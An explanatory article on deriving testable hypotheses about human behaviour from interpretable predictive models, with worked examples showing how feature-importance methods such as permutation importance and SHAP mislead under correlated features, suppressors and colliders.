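# Deriving hypotheses about human behaviour from interpretable predictive models

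## How a predictive model can suggest a hypothesis about people

Researchers in psychology, economics and political science use machine learning to predict what people will do, for example whether a judge will jail a defendant, how a player will move in a game, or what price a person will put on a gamble. Some then identify which properties of a case the fitted model's predictions depend on, describe those properties in words, and test the descriptions as claims about human behaviour. Producing such a claim is called hypothesis generation, and is separate from testing it.

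A predictive model here is one fitted to data to predict an outcome for cases outside that data. A feature is any measurable property of a case that the model may use, such as a survey answer, the size of a prize or how well groomed a face looks.

Social scientists have exact rules for testing hypotheses but hardly any for finding them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) describe finding a hypothesis as data analysis that researchers do in their heads, using cases they remember and a process they cannot fully report. They propose giving part of that search to an algorithm that works on recorded cases.

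A fitted model might contain information that nobody has stated. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) predict the mathematics grades of pupils in Portugal, first from their grades in Portuguese alone. In this linear model, each extra point in Portuguese goes with about 0.77 of a point more in mathematics, and the mean squared error on test data is 16.0. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education, reduces the error to 8.9. So the other attributes, or the ways in which they combine, carry information about mathematics grades that the linear model leaves out. But nobody can read that information directly from the network, because a large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

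People who search through cases by eye have a different problem, which is that they find too many explanations. Suppose every case has twenty yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and just one feature determines the outcome. A case where the outcome occurred and a case where it did not will differ on about ten features, so an observer comparing them has about ten possible explanations, only one of which is right. Ludwig and Mullainathan use this argument to explain why ideas that look good in a handful of cases so often fail elsewhere. The standard protection is held-out data, which are cases that researchers exclude from all model fitting and hypothesis generation and use only for testing.

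To turn an accurate prediction into a hypothesis, researchers must name the pattern behind it. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a 2021 model by Pierson and colleagues that predicts patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians can. Something in the knee that doctors do not recognise is causing pain, but the study could not isolate it. Similarly, if researchers can say only that one group of defendants goes to jail more often than another, they can conclude nothing about other courtrooms. A named pattern, such as "skin colour affects detention", lets readers ask whether the same holds for police stops, or after dark.

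Naming the pattern is part of exploratory research, in which the analyst starts with no definite hypothesis and looks for one. Confirmatory research starts from a stated hypothesis and looks for evidence for or against it. The distinction is old in statistics, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) applies it to studies of explanation tools, most of which concern exploration. The two kinds of research need different data, because the cases that suggested a hypothesis will naturally fit it and so cannot be used to test it.

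### From score to tested hypothesis in four stages

Dell and Rambachan (2026) fit most methods for deriving hypotheses from predictive models into one sequence in their National Bureau of Economic Research lecture, *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*. The researcher scores each case, compares high-scoring cases with low-scoring ones, names the difference, and tests the named difference on new data. The methods otherwise look very different, as some involve artificial faces and others use language models to read case notes.

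An invented example illustrates all four. A public library has kept 3,000 reminders that its staff wrote to borrowers with overdue books, along with a record of whether each book came back within a week. The librarians want to know what makes a reminder work. They set aside 1,000 reminders as held-out data and explore the other 2,000.

The librarians first train a model to predict, from a reminder's wording, the probability that the book comes back, and they use that probability as the reminder's score. They could instead have scored each reminder by whether the book came back, but Dell and Rambachan give two reasons why researchers usually prefer the prediction. Outcomes are noisy (a borrower may have been on holiday), and a model can also score cases that never occurred, which matters for methods that generate artificial cases. Researchers can also turn each text into an embedding, a list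 of numbers that places similar texts close together, and use directions in that space as scores.

Next, the librarians compare the reminders with the highest scores to those with the lowest. They compare only reminders for books that were overdue by the same length of time, because they already know that lateness matters. With images, researchers can instead use a morph, an artificial copy of a picture altered just enough to raise or lower the prediction. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example of anyone doing the same with text.

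A person or a language model then describes what separates the two piles. Here, the description is that many of the high-scoring reminders mention that someone else is waiting for the book. This description is a hypothesis, and it also defines a measurement *h*(*x*), which is 1 if reminder *x* mentions someone waiting and 0 if it does not.

For the evaluation the librarians unlock the held-out reminders. Coders who know nothing of the scores mark each one. Of the 200 that mention a waiting reader, 130 brought the book back (65%). Of the 800 that do not, 400 did (50%). The hypothesis has what Dell and Rambachan call validity, the difference in average outcome between cases with the feature and cases without it:

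E[*y* | *h*(*x*) = 1] − E[*y* | *h*(*x*) = 0] = 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15

Fifteen percentage points is about four standard errors in samples of this size, so chance is a poor explanation. (Had the librarians tried fifty names, they would have needed a stricter threshold, a problem that comes up again with headlines.)

Dell and Rambachan call the separation of the two sets of reminders a firewall. As long as it holds, the test is the same whether the hypothesis came from a hunch or a neural network. Dell and Rambachan also warn that language models may have been trained on the held-out texts. Holding reminders back for the test leaves fewer for finding the pattern, and whether researchers can safely reuse data for both purposes is still an open question.

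### How much of the signal the names capture

A valid hypothesis may still cover only a sliver of what the model has picked up. The usual measure is completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a theory or a set of hypotheses captures:

completeness = (performance of the hypotheses − naive baseline) ÷ (performance of the benchmark − naive baseline)

The benchmark is a flexible model that uses the full data, and the naive baseline is a crude rule such as guessing. In the library example, performance is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.50, and the single feature "mentions a waiting reader" scores 0.548 on the held-out reminders. If the full-text model scores 0.66, the feature achieves 0.048 of the model's 0.16 improvement over guessing, so completeness is 30% and most of what the model uses is still unidentified.

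The measure comes from economics, where *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a way to judge theories. One of the paper's data sets holds the prices that 179 students in Zurich put on 50 simple lotteries. Predicting that everyone names the lottery's average payout gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, which allows for a general dislike of risk, reduces the error to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduces it to 67.38. Most of the remaining error cannot be removed by any rule based on the lottery alone, because different people price the same lottery differently. Even the benchmark, a table that predicts the average answer to each lottery, has an error of 65.58. Completeness here is the theory's reduction in error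 divided by the benchmark's reduction, so prospect theory is (103.81 − 67.38) ÷ (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, complete. Expected utility theory is 11% complete.

Such percentages depend on the data set and the list of features. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one collection of 359 games and 97% complete on another, of 175 games in which one move is clearly the best reply to a random opponent. With text and images, no two cases are alike, so nobody can build a table of averages. The benchmark then has to be a trained model, which may itself miss a good deal of what is predictable, and a set of hypotheses that only matches the model may miss just as much.

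### Three claims about one feature

If the librarians told all their staff to mention waiting readers after the held-out test, they would be treating three different claims as one: that the model uses the feature, that the feature predicts behaviour in new data, and that the feature causes the behaviour. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate these claims by asking, for each, what it would mean for the feature to be irrelevant.

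A feature is irrelevant to the model if changing it, with everything else fixed, never changes the prediction. In symbols, the prediction function *f*(*x*) equals some function *g* of the other features alone, for every *x*. This is a claim about software, so the evidence for it comes from running the software. The librarians can delete the sentence about the waiting reader from a few hundred reminders and check whether the predicted probability falls. Permutation importance and Shapley values, which the next section explains, also describe how a model depends on its features.

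A feature is irrelevant to prediction if the best predictor without it does as well as the best predictor with it. Researchers can test this only against outcomes, which should come from held-out data. They also have to say whether they mean the feature alone or the feature added to all the others. If every reminder that mentions a waiting reader also contains the word "reserved", each feature predicts returns by itself, but neither improves a prediction that already uses the other.

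A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to a different value would never change the distribution of outcomes. Raskutti and colleagues write this as P(*Y* | do(*X* = *a*)) = P(*Y* | do(*X* = *b*)) for all values *a* and *b*, where "do" means that somebody sets the value rather than observes it. The library's held-out test cannot show whether mentioning a waiting reader is causally irrelevant, because there is a likely confounder, a third factor that affects both the feature and the outcome and can link them even if neither causes the other. Staff mention a waiting reader only when there is one. Readers queue for new thrillers, and people finish thrillers quickly, so popularity could produce the whole 15 points. To find out, the librarians would take only books that have a queue and toss a coin to decide whether each reminder mentions it. Where experiments are impossible, researchers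 need another design whose assumptions they can state and defend.

None of the three claims guarantees another. A model can use a feature that predicted well in the training data only by luck, or ignore a feature that predicts well because a close substitute is available. As *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out, a model can also rely on consequences of what it predicts. For example, a model of illness may rely on a medicine that patients take because they are ill. A real cause, meanwhile, may not improve the prediction. If the sentence about the waiting reader works by getting borrowers to book a collection, and the data include those bookings, then the sentence adds nothing to the prediction.

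Researchers often treat an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP (which computes Shapley values) or LIME, two popular explanation tools. About 42.5% of the studies made this leap, for instance by drawing conclusions about what makes customers leave. Freiesleben and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to the tools, whose designers often don't distinguish between checking a model and learning about what it represents. They think well-designed methods can support inferences about the world, but only about associations unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

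Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that limit, writing that "causality can only be known after causal testing". They argue that searching for correlations is still worthwhile, because somebody has to decide which ideas are worth testing in an experiment, and because showing that an idea is false is also useful.

### Where artefacts enter

An artefact is a pattern the model uses that comes from the data collection, the model, the explanation method or the naming of the feature, rather than from the behaviour under study. Artefacts are not worth testing in an experiment.

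A model's predictions can depend on faults in its data. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a set of photographs in which every dog is outdoors and every cat indoors, so a model can tell the animals apart partly by the background. In a more realistic example, the philosopher Emily Sullivan points out that Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts diseases from hospital records, may rely on doctors testing some kinds of patient more often than others. Leakage, where training gives a model information that it would not have in a fair test, is another such fault and has led to retractions that a later section describes.

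When two features are strongly correlated, an algorithm can put its weight on either, and small accidents in the training sample may decide which. The predictions barely change, so measuring accuracy won't reveal the problem. This is an example of what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well while relying on different features. A researcher who fits one of these models and reports its most heavily weighted feature may be reporting a result of chance. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that agreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a useful sign of whether those explanations matched the truth. Refitting the model several times to check for agreement takes little effort, so it is hard to justify leaving it out.

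Explanation methods add errors of their own, even when the model is sound. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood around a single case, and its results depend on how it defines that neighbourhood. Raskutti and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a prediction. Some of these maps were insensitive to the model or the labels they were meant to explain.

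An inventive researcher naming the feature could come up with a theory from almost any two piles of reminders, even if the theory owed nothing to the model. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem, after the ink blots in which people see what is already on their minds. They therefore asked outside participants with no stake in the result to describe the differences, and checked whether many of them independently gave the same answer. Language models can replace the participants, but Dell and Rambachan expect people and language models to identify different things in the same examples, and few studies have compared the two systematically.

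Testing on held-out data catches some of these errors better than others. An imagined name will usually fail to predict anything in new cases, and so will a feature that only looked important because of a quirk in one fitted model or one explanation. Held-out data are less likely to reveal a fault in the data collection, because the held-out cases normally come from the same collection. If all the dogs are outdoors in the training photographs, they are outdoors in the held-out photographs too, so "grass in the background" will score very well on the test. Detecting such a fault takes data from another source or someone who knows how the data were collected.

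### Exploration as the proper use of explanations

The best-known defence of using model explanations in science is *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Zednik and Boelsen (2020). Explainable AI is a set of techniques that show why a model gives the outputs it does. Engineers and regulators value these techniques mostly for making opaque models easier to understand. Zednik and Boelsen argue that scientists can also use them for exploration, and describe three ways to do so.

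One way to draw a hypothesis from a predictive model is to find out which regularity it tracks. Sullivan argued that the obstacle to learning from a system like Deep Patient is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Zednik and Boelsen reply that Shapley values and heatmaps reduce this uncertainty by showing which regularity the model tracks. It would be reassuring to find that Deep Patient's diabetes predictions depend on weight, but if they depend on something no doctor has considered, that may be a discovery. Zednik and Boelsen concede that these techniques cannot show whether the regularity is causal.

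Zednik and Boelsen look for causes using counterfactual explanations, which specify what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, a bank customer might learn that a higher income would have produced a better credit score. That inference is safe because the bank's model sets the score. A medical model only predicts a patient's health, so it may predict less diabetes after weight loss even if weight loss makes no difference. Zednik and Boelsen therefore call causal inferences from scientific models "insecure", but they still consider them useful for suggesting hypotheses. If the counterfactuals for a low risk of diabetes tend to combine weight loss with the absence of sleep apnoea, a researcher could test whether excess weight matters mainly in people who also have apnoea.

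In cognitive science, researchers can extract a short list of rules or a decision tree from a network that performs some human task, and propose that people follow the same procedure. This assumes that trained networks and brains use similar algorithms, an assumption that Zednik and Boelsen themselves call only "not wholly unreasonable".

The case for exploration is convincing, but its claims about causal inference are weak. A counterfactual explanation shows how the model responds to an altered input, so it supports the claim that the model uses the altered feature. Inferring causes from this requires assuming that the model has the causal structure right, which is the point in doubt. The 2020 abstract describes investigators as engaging in causal inference, whereas the abstract of the journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), more carefully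 describes them as identifying "starting points for future investigations of (potentially) causal relationships". Freiesleben and colleagues raise a different objection, that Zednik and Boelsen "remain vague" about how a model connects to the phenomenon.

In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo (2024) suggests that researchers look first at where the data a model relies on differ from the data experts consider important. The advice is sensible, but an artefact would also produce such a disagreement, and Mengaldo warns that spurious correlations could lead scientists to pursue the wrong question.

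Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, accordingly insist that researchers put explanations drawn from a model into testable form, like any other scientific explanation. Their discussion of scurvy also shows that an experiment can succeed before anyone has identified the cause precisely. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 British sailors received a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Only the discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. The librarians could meet the same difficulty. If their coin-toss experiment succeeds, the reason may be the waiting reader, or it may be that the extra sentence makes the reminder sound as though a person wrote it. They would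 need a second experiment, with a different friendly sentence, to tell which.

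## Simulated data: what importance scores recover when the answer is known

With real data, researchers cannot check whether the features with the highest importance scores are the ones that determine the outcome, because they do not know which features do. They therefore test the scores on simulated data. They write an equation that produces the outcome, generate thousands of cases from it, train a model on those cases, and compare the highest-scoring features with the features in the equation.

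In these tests, the common importance scores work well when the features are independent and much less well when they correlate. This matters for most research on people, because answers to surveys such as the World Values Survey nearly always correlate.

### Three ways to describe what a model relies on

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the values of one feature are shuffled across cases. The researcher takes a fitted model *f* and a set of test cases, swaps the values of feature *j* at random among the cases, leaves every other feature alone, and lets the same model predict again. With squared error, the score is

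PI*ⱼ* = average of (*y* − *f*(*x*⁽*ʲ*⁾))² − average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))²

where *x*⁽*ʲ*⁾ is a case with the shuffled value of feature *j*. A score of zero means that the model predicts just as well with scrambled values as with the true ones. The score describes one fitted model on one data set, and it has no direction, so it cannot show whether a high value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

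A Shapley value is a feature's share of one prediction, averaged over all orders in which features could be added. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate, and SHAP applies it to features. Let *v*(*S*) be the prediction when the model knows only the features in the set *S*, and let *n* be the number of features. Then

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

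where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *j*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when *j* joins the features in *S*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *j* in a random order. With two features, the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [ *v*({1}) − *v*(∅) ] + ½ [ *v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2}) ]

The features' shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. To rank features over a whole data set, researchers usually average the absolute values of each feature's shares.

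Most models cannot run with features missing, so defining *v*(*S*) requires a rule for filling them in. The marginal version uses values from randomly chosen cases, while the conditional version uses only cases that match on the known features. The two versions agree only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The most common software uses the marginal version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026).

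A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes with one feature. The researcher sets that feature to the same value in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Like shuffling, this can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

### A feature that only corrects another feature

Suppose a charity wants to predict how much people give anonymously. The amount *y* depends only on how generous they are, *a*, so *y* = *a*. A questionnaire asks people to rate their own generosity, but their answers also reflect how keen they are to look good, *b*, so the self-rating is *x*₁ = *a* + *b*. A separate scale measures only how keen they are to look good, so *x*₂ = *b*. *a* and *b* are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

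The model *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ has zero error, because subtracting the flattery from the self-rating leaves *a*. *x*₂ on its own is uncorrelated with donations, since keen people give neither more nor less than anyone else.

If the charity shuffles *x*₂, each person gets someone else's keenness *b*′, and the prediction becomes *a* + *b* − *b*′. The error is the difference between two independent quantities that each have variance 1, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. If the charity shuffles *x*₁ instead, the error is (*a* + *b*) − (*a*′ + *b*′), and the mean squared error rises to 4. The permutation importance of *x*₂ is half that of the self-rating, even though *x*₂ has nothing to do with donations.

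The other methods give similar answers. The partial dependence plot for *x*₂ is a straight line with a slope of −1, suggesting that people who are keener to look good give less. The marginal Shapley value of *x*₂ is −*x*₂, so being one unit keener than average lowers the prediction by one unit. An ordinary regression on both features gives weights of 1 and −1, so the problem is not limited to machine learning. But an experiment that made people keener to look good would not change what they gave. It would not change the model's prediction either, because self-ratings would rise by the same amount as *x*₂ and the two changes would cancel. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make this point with an almost identical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, and question what it means to say that a model "uses" such a feature.

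Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor, a feature that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model needs a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high, so age will look important. They list permutation importance, partial dependence plots, SHAP and LIME among the methods that credit suppressors. In an earlier benchmark with linear data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods performed poorly for the same reason.

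*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that looking only at the top of the ranking is also unreliable. If keenness to look good had a variance of 9 instead of 1, the two scores in the charity example would be 20 and 18, and the suppressor would rank above any genuine predictor of donations that scored less than 18.

The score for *x*₂ correctly describes the model, since no model could get the mean squared error below 0.5 without that feature, but it is not a finding about donors. A researcher who noticed that *x*₂ had high importance but no correlation with donations could form a better hypothesis about the questionnaire, that people's ratings of their own generosity contain flattery. In this example, that hypothesis is true.

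### Features that share the credit

A second example shows the opposite problem, in which a feature that matters looks unimportant. Suppose a survey asks the same question twice, so that *x*₂ is an exact copy of *x*₁. The answer has variance 1, and the outcome *y* equals *x*₁. Any weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ that add up to 1 give perfect predictions.

If a model puts all its weight on *x*₁, shuffling *x*₁ raises the squared error by 2. If it gives each of the two copies a weight of 0.5, shuffling one changes the prediction by only half the difference between two independent answers, so the squared error rises by (½)² × 2 = 0.5. Both models make identical predictions on unshuffled data, yet the same question scores 2 in one and 0.5 in the other. Even added together, the scores of the two copies in the second model come to only 1.

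The loss grows with the number of copies. Ten copies with a weight of 0.1 each would score 0.02 each, so a questionnaire's best-covered theme could rank below a much weaker theme that has only one question. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) describes the same effect of correlated group size in random forests, which average many decision trees. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* uses real questionnaire data, including the 16PF personality test, whose traits correlate substantially, and cautions that permutation importance may understate individual traits for this reason.

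Shapley values divide the credit differently. If the model weights the copies equally, the marginal and conditional versions both give each copy half. If the model uses only *x*₁, the marginal version gives *x*₁ all the credit, while the conditional version still gives half to *x*₂ because it carries the same information. Crediting *x*₂ is an error for someone checking the software, since the model doesn't use it, but it may be more sensible for someone studying people, since the data give no reason to prefer one copy to the other.

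### Results from larger simulations

Exact copies and perfect models are rare, so it is more useful to know how much ordinary correlations distort importance scores. Cickovic and Serafino tested this in *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground. They generated two data sets of 50,000 cases and 50 features, one with independent features and the other with correlated features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the true ranking was the order of the weights. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

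With independent features, all four methods came close to the true ranking, as measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With correlated features, the median rank correlation fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 in most combinations of model and method, and in some runs the rank correlation was negative. One of the three strongest features often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten. The median absolute correlation between two features was only about 0.20.

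This test is strict because Cickovic and Serafino count a feature as unimportant if it has little weight in the equation, even if it correlates with a strong feature and would predict the outcome quite well by itself. A researcher who only wants to know what predicts behaviour could accept some of the apparent errors.

Correlation between features does not by itself make permutation importance misrank them. In a correctly fitted linear model, shuffling a feature raises the squared error by twice its squared weight times its variance, however strongly it correlates with the others. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) simulated 1,000 data sets for each setting. A correctly specified linear model ranked the features correctly at every level of correlation, but the permutation importance of a random forest ranked two correlated features higher as the correlation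 between them increased.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) offers an explanation. When two features correlate strongly, shuffling one of them creates combinations that hardly occur in the training data. A flexible model's predictions for those combinations are close to arbitrary, and the resulting errors affect the importance score. The paper concludes that the errors come from using flexible models and correlated features together. This is a problem for hypothesis generation, because flexible models are the ones that might contain a pattern nobody has noticed.

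*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, in the linear case, a feature that contributes nothing itself but is correlated with other features can keep a non-zero importance score however large the test set is. Researchers who treat any score above zero as a discovery will therefore make false discoveries.

In *Interpretable machine learning for psychological research*, Henninger, Debelak and colleagues (2025) use simulated examples with random forests and neural networks to show that correlated predictors can distort both how relevant a feature appears and the shape of its apparent effect. They still consider the techniques useful for describing complex relationships if researchers interpret them critically. Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2025) also use a simulation in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Handbook for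 Psychologists* to show how correlated predictors affect different explanation methods. They cover methods including permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME and SHAP, and describe the procedure for establishing a predictor's importance as less settled than it is for traditional statistical models.

*Permutation Feature Importance for Correlated Variables* (Ableidinger, 2025), a master's thesis in psychology at the University of Vienna, used only two predictors and one outcome and varied the covariances among them. Permutation importance was accurate when the predictors were uncorrelated. It remained predictable when they were correlated but equally related to the outcome. In other cases it was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the size of the error had no clear link to the size of the correlation, so researchers could not simply correct for it. Ableidinger advises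 against using permutation importance with correlated predictors at all.

Importance scores can miss an indirect cause of the outcome, as Vowels (2022) showed in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*. Vowels simulated 10,000 cases with eight features and an outcome. One feature, *X*, affects the outcome through another feature, *D*, and has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. A third feature, *H*, is a consequence of the outcome. A random forest given all eight features relied almost entirely on *H*, and both its built-in importance scores and its SHAP values made *X* look irrelevant. Linear regression and a neural network spread the importance over more features but also missed *X*. It became important to them only when Vowels removed both *H* and *D*. In a comparison data set, where eight independent features had equal effects, every method scored them equally.

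The model had been fitted correctly. *X* adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known, just as the library's sentence about a waiting reader adds nothing once the data include booked collections. But a researcher choosing what to change in an experiment would have discarded *X*, one of the best candidates.

### Why the data alone cannot settle the matter

The charity's numbers could equally describe household savings. Let *x*₁ be a household's income, *x*₂ its spending, and *y* its savings, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Suppose that households with higher incomes also spend more, and that spending and savings are uncorrelated. The variances, correlations, model and importance scores of 4 and 2 can then all be identical to those in the charity example. But a household that spends a pound less on the same income saves a pound more, so spending deserves its score, whereas keenness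 to look good does not. No calculation on the two data sets could reveal this difference.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue on these grounds that importance scores need causal knowledge. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading is

*G* = 85 + 0.4 *C* + 40 *Y* + noise

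where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, *Y* is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In the simulation 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat that morning.

Two patients could have the same reading of 125 but very different probabilities of diabetes. If one ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, which would produce exactly this reading without diabetes, the probability is far below 1%. If the other ate 20 grams, which would produce a reading of about 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, the probability is about 95%. For the same reading, a good model therefore lowers its prediction when breakfast was large. The Shapley values for carbohydrate are negative, as though a big breakfast protected people from diabetes.

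This illusion arises because breakfast and diabetes both affect the glucose reading. A variable with two causes is called a collider, and two unrelated causes become related among cases with the same value of the collider. If the reading is high and breakfast does not explain it, diabetes probably does. The ordinary Shapley calculation compares predictions among patients with the same reading, so its scores reflect this artificial link. Identifying colliders requires knowing what causes what, which generally cannot be determined from observations alone. Martin and Haufe therefore consider it implausible that any score built only from data and a model could remove the problem.

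Their alternative, cc-Shapley, keeps the Shapley weights but treats the other features as if somebody had set them. The ordinary method measures what feature *Xⱼ* adds to a set *S* of observed features as

E[*Y* | *Xⱼ*, *S*] − E[*Y* | *S*]

and cc-Shapley replaces this with

E[*Y* | *Xⱼ*, do(*S*)] − E[*Y* | do(*S*)]

If somebody forces the glucose reading to 125, for instance by tampering with the meter, the reading carries no information about breakfast or diabetes. The artificial link between them disappears, and carbohydrate gets a score of zero. Knowing what the patient ate still helps the doctor interpret the glucose reading, but this benefit counts towards the reading's score.

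In another simulation, Martin and Haufe predicted diabetes from body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, although it goes with a higher risk both in the simulation and in reality. The cc-Shapley values had the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. Where a second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing its value usually changed the first feature's apparent importance a good deal, but setting its value did not.

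The method requires researchers to know the causal graph, a diagram of which variable affects which, or to estimate it under further assumptions. They must also assume that no hidden confounders exist. In the 3,000 linear systems, an algorithm could recover the graph from the data, but it relied on the relationships being linear and the noise not being normally distributed. The exact calculation also quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. The Bank Underground data has 50 features, so each feature would have 2⁴⁹ (more than 500 trillion) sets of other features to consider, and each set would require fitting two models.

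Even with a correct graph, a high cc-Shapley value does not show that a feature causes the outcome, because the method intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it scores. The glucose reading gets a high score because diabetes raises it, and lowering the reading would not cure diabetes. So cc-Shapley deals with suppressors, but a researcher looking for something to change still has to check whether the feature affects the outcome.

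### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Researchers have proposed several less demanding fixes. The two worked examples show what some of them achieve. The figures are increases in mean squared error.

| Method | Self-rated generosity | Keenness to look good | Each of two identical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional shuffling | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropping the feature and refitting | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

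Conditional importance shuffles a feature only among cases that are alike in their other features, which avoids impossible combinations. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* recommends it to guard against false discoveries. But among people with the same self-rating, keenness to look good still varies and the model still uses it, so this suppressor keeps a score of 1. Among people with the same answer to one copy of a question, the other copy does not vary, so both copies score zero. A researcher who deleted every feature with a score of zero would lose the only information that determines the outcome. The scores also depend on the model. In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, conditional importance gave one of the correlated features and a third feature similar scores up to a correlation of 0.50 when the model was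 correct, but with a random forest the correlated feature's score was somewhat inflated even below that level.

Refitting means training the model again without the feature and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The full title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* includes the claim that variable importance "requires at least one more model". Refitting answers a clear question, whether the feature adds anything to the others, and doesn't require predictions for cases unlike the training data. It takes more computing, and the table shows the same limitations as for conditional shuffling, because keenness to look good improves accuracy when added to the other features and neither copy does.

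Grouping solves the problem of copies, because shuffling both identical questions together raises the error by the full 2. Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting features into meaningful clusters, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting importance for each cluster. They admit that defining the clusters can become a research task. A group score also doesn't show which feature in the group matters. If self-rated generosity and keenness to look good are grouped as "personality", the score hides the suppressor and leaves its role unexplained.

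Coding a single feature differently can have a similar effect. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, examined predictions of whether people in a United States census survey earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. When the researchers sorted ages into twelve equal ranges without changing the model, age fell to fifth place and its weight dropped from 0.99 to 0.37. Researchers who choose groups and categories after seeing the scores can therefore move a feature up or down the ranking, intentionally or not.

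Confidence intervals address uncertainty from the sample. Whitehouse and colleagues show that estimating the average size of a feature's SHAP values directly from a fitted model gives a result too biased for standard intervals to be valid, and they derive a corrected estimate. This would help a researcher decide whether one feature ranks above another beyond this particular sample, but it does not change what the score means. In the charity example, the true mean squared SHAP value of keenness to look good is 1, so a larger sample would only make the researcher more certain of a number unrelated to donors. The theory also requires that any mixture of feature values from two different cases could occur in the data, which rules out features that are exact copies of each other.

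Another check is to run several explanation methods and compare which features they rank as important. Disagreement is a useful warning, and it is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement is weaker evidence that a feature can be trusted, because ordinary shuffling, SHAP and partial dependence all assign importance to the suppressor.

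A simpler check is to measure how each feature relates to the outcome by itself. Vowels recommends mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and also detects curved relationships. In the charity example it is zero for keenness to look good, and in Vowels's simulation it would have drawn attention to *X*. However, checking features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. If two players each show heads or tails at random and one of them wins when the coins match, the winner can be predicted only from both coins together. Martin and Haufe object to one-feature-at-a-time measures for this reason, and researchers hope flexible models will find such combinations.

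Vowels also recommends causal discovery, in which an algorithm tests which variables remain related once others are known and uses the results to draw possible causal graphs. On the simulated data, one such algorithm recovered most of the graph but attached one feature to the wrong cause and could not determine the direction of some arrows. Such a graph may be good enough for choosing which hypotheses to test.

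Researchers who can create their own cases can do better by assigning every feature at random, as in the group games of a later section. Random assignment makes the features independent, the condition under which the scores did well in the simulations. It also prevents the outcome or a hidden third factor from influencing the features.

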